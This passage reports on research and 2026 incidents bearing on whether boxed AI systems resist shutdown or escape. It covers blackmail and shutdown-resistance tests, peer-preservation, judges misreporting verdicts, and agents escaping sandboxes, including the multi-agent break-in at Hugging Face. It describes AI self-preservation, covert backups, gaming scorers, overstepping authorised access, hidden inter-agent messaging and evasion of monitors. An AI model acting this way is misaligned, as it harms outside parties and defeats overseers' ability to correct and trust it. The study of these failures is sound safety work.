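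The model had no particular task that shutdown would interrupt, so this result is hard to explain as an attempt to protect one. The result is some evidence that models treat their own removal as bad in itself, but it fits equally well with a model continuing a familiar story.

### Why Claude did it

A year later, in *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic considered whether some part of Claude's training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour. They concluded that the main cause was too little safety training for situations in which the model could act. Almost all of Claude 4's safety training had consisted of ordinary conversations in which the model had no tools and could only reply. When it could act, it seems to have treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as an AI in such a story would.

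Two findings support this explanation. In a related test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude behaved worse when the prompt gave the AI a different name, although it also misbehaved often when the AI was called Claude. Changing the name would affect the role Claude was playing but not a reason to survive. Kutasov and colleagues also trained a model on invented stories about AIs that behave well, which reduced misbehaviour in the tests even though the stories weren't about blackmail. Training on a larger collection of such stories, plus documents describing how Anthropic wants Claude to behave, reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent.

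They found that showing a model the right action was much less effective than teaching it the reasons. For Claude Sonnet 4, they averaged the results of three tests, on blackmail, research sabotage and framing somebody for a crime:

| Additional training | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also explains its values | 3% |

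Kutasov and colleagues could lower the rate to about 1 percent by using more of the examples with explanations. A much smaller set of conversations, in which the AI only advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma, worked equally well. Those conversations were less like the tests, so the researchers expect the effect to carry over to more situations.

Role-play helps explain the blackmail, but a guard would still have reason to worry. A supervisor whose affair becomes public suffers the same harm whether the AI wanted to survive or was acting out a story. Armstrong's design, with its metal room, suspicious technician and ring of explosives, also resembles science fiction much more than an office inbox does. An oracle trained on human writing would have learned that boxed AIs in stories usually escape. Even if it had no lasting goals of its own, being boxed could lead it to play an AI that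 tries to escape.

### Newer models and the suspicion of being tested

Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on this test, never blackmailing anyone, according to heise's *Anthropic finds answer*. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) describes a replication with models from several vendors, using the published blackmail scenario and another about corporate espionage. The models refused to blackmail when they used ordinary step-by-step reasoning, but with a longer form of reasoning their replies often ran out of space before they had finished refusing. The paper concludes that a real test now needs harder, less public scenarios.

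Part of the improvement could come from training on scenarios built like this test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 are the only released Claude models trained that way. A perfect score on a familiar test is weak evidence of how a model will behave in unfamiliar situations. Kutasov and colleagues found that Sonnet 4.5 had a blackmail rate near zero but misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training.

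A model might also behave well because it suspects it is being tested. Lynch and colleagues report that Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate rose from 0 to about 7 percent when researchers suppressed its internal signs of recognising a test. Claude Opus 4's rate was 96 percent, so most of the improvement seems to be real. Still, a score of zero can overstate how safe a model is when it believes the threat is real.

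A model told that a scenario is real may not believe it. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained a small open model to treat statements in a marked part of its prompt as true. They then used such statements to try to change whether the model suspected it was being tested in some of the *Agentic Misalignment* scenarios. This didn't clearly work better than putting the same text in an ordinary prompt. Sutradhar and Roger think small models often act as if they believe whatever is in the prompt anyway. A more capable model could be harder to convince, and a superintelligence probably harder still.

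A model can misbehave even when it suspects it is being tested. In another of Lynch and colleagues' simulations, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged a research project in 11 of 20 runs. It did so in 7 of the 12 runs in which it had mentioned that this might be a test, and in 4 of the other 8. These numbers are too small to show whether suspicion made a difference.

### A shutdown in the middle of a maths test

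Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous abilities in AI, used a less dramatic set-up. They gave thirteen models a list of maths problems to solve one at a time. Partway through, each model learned that asking for the next problem would shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer further problems.

Thorstad reports that the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown between 88 and 95 percent of the time. He argues that this isn't surprising, because they had instructions to finish the problems and no reason to think that shutdown would do anything except interrupt them. When the instructions told them to accept a shutdown, GPT-5 resisted 0 percent of the time and o3 2 percent, but Grok 4 still resisted 72 percent. Telling Grok 4 to shut down even if this interfered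 with its task lowered its rate only to 67 percent. The rate fell to 2 percent when the instruction took priority over "literally any other instruction".

That last instruction resembles the absolute priority for shutdown that Benavoli and colleagues proposed, but it is a sentence in a prompt rather than part of how the system makes decisions. A 2 percent failure rate is too high for a dangerous AI. If each request failed independently at that rate, the chance of at least one failure in 35 requests would be slightly over 50 percent.

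Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of AI models, suspected that the models were confused about their instructions. It ran a similar test on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 1,000 runs of each version, and counted a run as compliant only if the model went straight on to the step that would shut it down.

| What Gemini 2.5 Pro was facing | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| A shutdown during the task, with no advance instruction | 7% |
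| An advance instruction to allow a shutdown | 84% |
| A clear statement that shutdown mattered more than the task, and how to comply | 100% |
| The same, plus a warning that a newer model would replace it | 100% |
| A shutdown only after it had finished the task | 100% |

The model sabotaged its shutdown in only some of the runs outside the 7 percent. In many, it did something else first, such as trying to hand in its answers early. In 33 percent of the runs where it failed to comply, it reasoned that the shutdown notice might be part of the puzzle. It did so in 89 percent of the failures that followed an advance instruction.

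A threat of replacement made no difference once the instructions were clear, which counts against a strong drive to survive. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied with the clear instructions in all 500 runs of each version. But even a thousand runs without a failure are evidence only about that set-up. Palisade's clarified wording worked less well than DeepMind's, so a small change in phrasing can have a large effect.

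### Does it matter if the AI only wants to finish its work?

The DeepMind result shows that these models probably didn't value survival for its own sake, but Omohundro's argument doesn't depend on their doing so. A model that avoids shutdown because it has maths problems left to solve is treating survival as an instrumental goal, and it would have the same reason to avoid shutdown during many other tasks.

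The disagreement is mostly about where the goal comes from. If a model takes its goals from its instructions, operators can tell it that shutdown comes first, and the table suggests that current models will usually obey. A model that has acquired lasting goals from training would weigh that instruction against other considerations. The maths test can't show how such a model would behave, because the only goal in the test is one that the operators wrote down and could easily change.

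Operators could avoid much of the conflict with an oracle by never interrupting it while it is answering a question. The counterfactual oracle works roughly like this, since it shuts down after it has answered. All three models in the DeepMind test allowed a shutdown after their work was done. This would help less with an oracle whose goal included its score on future questions, because its work would never be finished.

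Ambiguous instructions can't easily explain at least one case. In one of Lynch and colleagues' simulations, Gemini 3.1 Pro ran as an independent agent with an explicit instruction to "comply gracefully" with any shutdown. When its operator asked it to wrap up its work, it reasoned that it first had to back itself up because it couldn't risk deletion, although no unfinished task required it to preserve itself. After the operator told it to remove the backup, it secretly kept another one. This is a single transcript from a search for striking failures, so it can't be used to estimate how often such things happen.

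### When one AI decides another's fate

The case for using an AI to contain the oracle depends on that AI being willing to report the oracle or switch it off. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* tested eight models, including GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, in situations where doing their assigned task could lead to another model's shutdown. Nobody told them to protect the other model, and they knew only that it existed and how it had behaved towards them. All eight sometimes protected it, for example by giving misleading answers, interfering with the shutdown, or trying to copy the other model to safety.

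The rate reached 99 percent in some cases. Models did more for a peer that had cooperated with them, but they also protected some they recognised as uncooperative. Models were more likely to resist their own shutdown when a peer was present.

Yang, in *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, tested that last effect separately with four models. GPT-4o resisted its own shutdown 1 percent of the time when no peer was mentioned and 43 percent when one was. For Gemini 3 Flash, the rates were 2 and 83 percent. Some models overrode the shutdown decision, some objected on principle, and some complied fully.

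Nobody knows why this happens. Fortune (2026) reports that the University of California researchers who studied peer preservation suggest models may have learned it from human writing, in which people protect those they care about and even strangers. They also mention a general reluctance to harm other agents, or "something resembling AI solidarity". A model might also infer that a past relationship matters simply because the prompt mentions it, much as emails revealing an affair can prompt a model to attempt blackmail. That would explain why cooperative peers got more help, and perhaps why the mere presence of a peer had such a large effect.

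Whatever the cause, it could make collusion easier than the earlier calculation about bribery suggested. Unlike a selfish guard, one that doesn't want the oracle to die could collude without trusting the oracle to deliver a promised reward. The guard would also read everything the oracle writes, so the two would share a longer history than the models in these tests had. Operators could use a new guard with no memory of the oracle for each session, but it would be worse at noticing a plan spread over many sessions.

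A guard that falsely reports that all is well is much more dangerous than one that openly refuses to shut down another AI, because the operators can respond to an open refusal by replacing the guard or cutting the power themselves.

Lynch and colleagues tested something close to that. They asked models to judge whether another AI had followed its operator's instructions. In every transcript, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused on moral grounds, for instance because the work involved mass surveillance, so the correct verdict was "not compliant". In one version, the judges learned that this verdict would help to train such refusals out of future models, and in another, they learned that a verdict of "compliant" would do so.

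| Judge | Wrong when the truth would discourage refusals | Wrong when the truth would not |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 85.6% | 16.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.4% | 3.3% |

The transcripts were the same in both versions, so the difference comes from what the judges expected to happen next. Some judges wrote in their reasoning that an honest verdict would teach future models to obey harmful orders. Removing the sentence about consequences helped, but Mythos Preview was still wrong 27.8 percent of the time. A stricter definition of compliance reduced its error rate to 6.7 percent, mainly because the model then usually declined to give a verdict.

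Models from other developers made far fewer such errors, between about 1 and 14 percent. The comparison is unfair to Claude because the researchers chose transcripts about values that Claude models hold strongly, and didn't look as hard for topics that would tempt the other models. The result suggests that a judge is least reliable when it thinks the oracle is in the right, and when it knows that an honest report will lead to the oracle's deletion or retraining. It isn't evidence that a judge would cover for an oracle with bad aims.

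Operators could hide the consequences from the guard, but a capable guard would probably guess them. Making the consequences milder is safer. If a report led only to a withheld answer and a human review, a sympathetic guard would have less reason to lie.

### From today's agents to a superintelligent oracle

Thorstad accepts that some current models resist shutdown in some situations, and doesn't dispute that some future ones probably will unless somebody intervenes. He objects to the further claim that they would still resist when doing so would lead to an existential catastrophe. Palisade's maths test involved no serious harm and was a single study of a single task, and most of the resistance that remained after the instructions were made clearer came from Grok 4. Better instructions removed all the resistance in DeepMind's version.

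These are good reasons not to predict a catastrophe from a maths test, but they apply less to a boxed oracle, which could try to escape without expecting a catastrophe to follow. The tests show that an AI can resist shutdown even when nobody has built in a survival instinct, as nobody did with these models. We can't use them to estimate how likely a superintelligence is to resist, because the rates vary from 0 to 96 percent depending on the model, its training and a few sentences in the prompt.

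The tests also leave out most of what the mathematical models cover. In those models, whether an agent tries to escape depends on its odds of being shut down and of getting out. Researchers could test this by changing only those odds in the story. If a language model's behaviour changed with the odds, it would be reasoning about its own survival. If its behaviour instead changed with the AI's name or how dramatic the emails were, as Claude 4's partly did, it would be closer to playing a role. The experiments also don't include a guard that responds to the AI's preparations with its own, so they provide no direct evidence of an arms race.

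More capable models may make such experiments harder to interpret. Much of the evidence about motives comes from what models write while they reason, and Lynch and colleagues warn that this written reasoning may not reflect what drives the models' choices. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a UK AI Security Institute study, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee, in some respects faster than the researchers had expected.

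Finally, the models in the blackmail and maths tests were agents with tools, while an oracle only answers questions, but Claude 4's history suggests that the results are still relevant to oracles. Its safety training consisted almost entirely of conversations. That training had worked well enough for models that people used for conversation, but it failed when the model could act. An oracle could likewise answer honestly for years and still behave differently the first time a flaw in its box let it do something besides answer.

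## AI systems that left their test environments in 2026

During 2026, several AI systems found flaws in the environments meant to contain them and got out. They were agents with tools, not oracles, and most of them were in training or taking tests of their hacking ability. The escapes are directly relevant to the argument's premises that flaws exist and that a capable AI will use the ones it finds. They provide much less evidence about fear of shutdown, because none of the accounts discussed here includes a threat to the system's existence, and in most cases leaving was useful for the task.

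### Two cases from the spring

The first case to attract wide attention, in March, involved ROME, an agent that a team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba was training to carry out software tasks. Without being asked to, the agent opened a connection to an outside computer and used some of the team's processors to mine cryptocurrency, which increased the team's costs. When a firewall raised alarms about the training servers, the team at first suspected an ordinary security problem, but it later blamed a side effect of reinforcement learning.

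Mining seems unlikely to have helped with the assigned tasks. Acquiring resources is one of the drives Omohundro listed, but the agent may instead have been repeating something that programs often do on other people's servers.

In April, Anthropic described a test in which a simulated user told an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to escape from its sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, and contact the researcher running the test. The model succeeded, and the researcher found out from an unexpected email. It also posted details of its method on several obscure public websites without being asked, which worried Anthropic more than the escape. The test is good evidence that the model could escape but poor evidence that it wanted to, because an obedient model would also have followed the instruction.

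### How OpenAI's models reached Hugging Face

In the largest known case, which came to light in July, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In its first public account, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) described the models as "hyperfocused" on a test called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent must break into a piece of software through one specified flaw and retrieve a secret string, called the flag. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full hacking ability and given them no direct internet access.

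Outside researchers then spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), found that about 95 percent of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in separate sandboxes and didn't intend them to communicate, but about 1,200 found a way to leave messages for one another. About 700 joined the attack.

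Many of the agents had been given tasks that nobody could solve. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of its targets can't be broken into through the specified flaw. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages.

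Within hours, the agents had found a way to cheat that produced the flag for any task. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and expected the scorer to also check how they had obtained the flag. They attacked Hugging Face largely to learn how to fool that check. OpenAI's version of the test didn't include the check, so the agents could have submitted their flags days earlier and passed.

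The agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one, and obtained some private data. They also used accounts on four other services and later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. OpenAI says the incident didn't affect its products or customers' data.

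OpenAI was slow to understand what was happening. In late May, one of its teams had noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet during training. In early July, the agents' traffic disabled an internal service. Security staff repaired it, accidentally deleting the messages, and let testing resume without realising what the messages meant. Hugging Face detected the intrusion on its own and had contacted the FBI by the time OpenAI realised that its models were responsible. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI's investigators to the agents.

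Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports OpenAI's explanation that the models were trying to complete their tests. In its own analysis, OpenAI blames four habits: cheating for reward, persisting with impossible tasks, communicating without permission, and adopting goals from other agents. It also admits its monitors of models' reasoning weren't running on these tests. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in, although it is judging them on an incident it has already studied closely.

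### What the agents were after

METR used AI to sort the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining the attack. These agents joined during the hour with the most new arrivals, and each could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login credentials in general | 66 |
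| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| A way to reset the software under attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The list doesn't include avoiding shutdown, but METR didn't have time to check the sorting in detail, and none of its seven research questions was about self-preservation. GPT-5.6 Sol, the public model that had taken part in the attack, did most of the analysis, and METR can't rule out that the model gave a misleading picture.

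The agents' actions are better evidence than another AI's summary of their reasons. Some agreed to experiments that would probably crash them or ruin their chance of passing, because the results could help other agents. One agent had a very large budget left but believed the scorer would fail it anyway. After others urged it to end its run for the group, it reasoned: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Another was reluctant to give up its remaining budget, but apparently went ahead after a reminder that it had promised.

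These agents seem to have valued continuing to run only for what they could still achieve, which fits survival as an instrumental goal and counts against a drive to survive for its own sake. In the mathematical models, an agent with little to lose takes risks to save itself. These agents also had little to lose, but they took risks for other agents. Unlike the models in the peer-preservation experiments, they weren't protecting their peers from being switched off. Some looked for agents with little budget left and pressed them to volunteer.

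Two thirds of the agents in METR's sample sought infrastructure or credentials in general. OpenAI found that some agents stopped thinking about their own tasks and gathered whatever might be useful to the group. These findings are evidence for what the instrumental convergence thesis predicts about acquiring resources, but not for what it predicts about self-preservation. They also match the earlier case of an oracle that leaves to gain something outside.

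The agents reacted mildly to losing access. Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July, after most of the leading agents had stopped running. One of those still running guessed that the service was overloaded and decided to wait.

### Other disclosures that summer

OpenAI disclosed a different escape one day before it admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that an unreleased OpenAI model left its sandbox and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub. OpenAI paused the model. Axios doesn't mention any threat to the model, but its description is too brief to establish a motive.

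Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 runs of its hacking tests and found three incidents, according to a Chinese newspaper report, 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). Claude Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 were taking tests at an outside evaluator when they reached real services on the internet. In one incident, a model uploaded a malicious package to a public library of Python software. Two affected companies didn't know anything had happened until Anthropic told them. Anthropic said the incidents happened because the test network had been isolated incorrectly. The report mentions no threat of shutdown.

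Three incidents in 141,000 runs is about one in 47,000. At that rate, a developer could expect about 21 incidents in a million such runs. The true rate could be higher, because the count excludes any escapes that went unrecognised.

### The September escape

On 20 September, an OpenAI research model left its test environment while working on an ordinary information-search task. 北京商报 reports that the model had used its search tool and had tried and failed to reach search engines directly. It then got around the network restrictions and contacted a public chatbot, apparently to get information for the task.

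This time OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later. OpenAI considered the incident less serious than the earlier ones, and the report describes no damage outside the company. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) adds that the company's kill switch failed.

The model escaped even though the training run already penalised this kind of escape. Oracle designs that rely on rewards to remove the motive to escape could fail in the same way. A penalty discourages the behaviour that the scorer catches, but the model may not generalise from it to avoid a route that nobody anticipated. OpenAI abandoned the run and planned a new one with more alignment training.

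### A determined model or a badly configured test?

METR's findings are the strongest evidence that the models knowingly pursued their aims past a limit. Agents in the Hugging Face attack often wrote that their actions were outside their task. One noted, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another objected to doing real harm, but then treated a fellow agent's "GO" message, which set a six-minute deadline, as permission. Such misgivings seldom stopped the agents, though a few refused to take part, and the group dropped a plan to email a dataset's owner after one agent vetoed it as manipulative.

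Anthropic's account of its three incidents emphasizes the test setup more. If somebody accidentally connects a supposedly simulated network to the internet, a model could attack a real company while believing it was still doing the exercise. That would be dangerous, but it wouldn't show that the model was willing to cross a known limit. Whether Claude understood that the companies were real is therefore very important, but the newspaper report doesn't make this clear.

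OpenAI partly accepts both explanations. It calls its models' behaviour misaligned, but also says it should have applied the safeguards it uses for its public products. When it later repeated ExploitGym with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software, the models' tendency to break into infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. The set-up had also made a large difference in the laboratory tests with shutdown threats. Still, a hundredfold reduction would leave seven of the 700 attackers, and in July all the other agents could often use what a single agent had discovered.

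The two explanations also support different parts of the argument. A badly configured test is a flaw in the box, and developers kept leaving such flaws even though they had good reason to be careful. A model that recognises a limit and goes past it is using a flaw, which fits the third premise. However, the reason in that premise is shutdown, while in these cases the need to pass a scorer on an impossible task was enough to prompt the behaviour.

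METR's findings also count against using AIs to guard one another. METR searched about 1,300 transcripts for agents that considered telling a human about the hacking, and found between three and six, none of which did. Some thought reporting wasn't their task, and others saw no easy way to do it. Operators could fix part of this by giving agents a reporting channel and telling them to use it, but an agent that accepts other agents' instructions as permission would still be a poor guard.

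### What OpenAI changed

After the July attack, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model that had led it, and paused some training. Under a new rule for the most serious alarms, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI ultimately wants a system that shuts down severe cases without waiting for a person.

The September escape led to a wider pause, in which OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. During the pause it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing the most advanced reinforcement learning. On 23 October, the company said that its frontier models would no longer have internet access during training (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting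 off internet access for frontier model training*).

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November and summarised in EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), describes the resulting system. Monitors follow everything frontier research models do, and work pauses automatically if a model reaches the internet. A central control system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Output also stops if the control system becomes unavailable, so a model would gain nothing by disabling it. OpenAI doesn't claim that the box is impossible to breach.

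At the pace recorded in July, a halt that takes 35 seconds would allow few further actions. Hugging Face's count implies about one action every 12 seconds, or about three before the halt took effect, compared with almost 150 during a 30-minute review. The prisoner in Vinge's comparison, however, would experience more than a year in those 35 seconds. In either case, the 35 seconds begin only when a person or a monitor orders the halt.

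California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The state alleges that experimental agents escaped containment more than 80 times, far more than the few cases described here (Katz, 2026, *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*). It also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the state's investigations (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*) and of making deceptive claims about safety (Scripps News, 2026, *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit*). Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the European Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, perhaps as soon as that month.

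### Is this the predicted arms race?

The 2026 incidents somewhat resemble the boxed-oracle scenario. OpenAI's staff closed one route out in early July, and new agents found others within days of the tests restarting. OpenAI then built stronger barriers and had its best models attack them. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that the models found ways out of hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet, and ways to communicate between tasks that should have been isolated.

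An arms race requires each side to respond to the other, but the agents mostly responded to their tasks. They worked hard because their tasks were impossible, and would presumably have worked as hard under looser security. METR did find that agents very often reasoned about how to get past automated security checks, which is a kind of response to security. But they focused on whatever blocked their next step, and rarely thought about hiding from people.

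OpenAI also controls both sides. It decides how capable the models are, how much computing power they get and how long they run, and it stopped them for eleven days. No country in an arms race can do that to its rival. But OpenAI can't control the competition from other developers, which gives it a reason to keep making the models stronger. The escapes look more like the general race between AI and containment that jarbon described.

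Using models to test the box may help containment keep up, because the defender can search for flaws first, using an attacker as capable as the models being contained. But the next model may be better at finding flaws than the models that tested its box. The method also depends on the testers reporting what they find. There is no sign that OpenAI's testers have withheld anything, but the July agents shared their discoveries freely with one another and never with a human. OpenAI could check by planting flaws and counting how many the testers report, provided the testers can't tell which flaws it planted.

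The new controls add a guard that acts quickly on suspicion, a condition for the predicted conflict that was mostly missing in July. Pausing a job threatens a model much less than deleting the model would, but OpenAI deactivated the model behind the July attack and abandoned the training run behind the September escape. Later models may well learn about both from public reports. For a model whose only goal is its present task, being stopped would be one more obstacle to work around. A model with lasting goals would have a reason to keep its monitors from becoming suspicious, but nobody has reported an escape in which a model acted for that reason.
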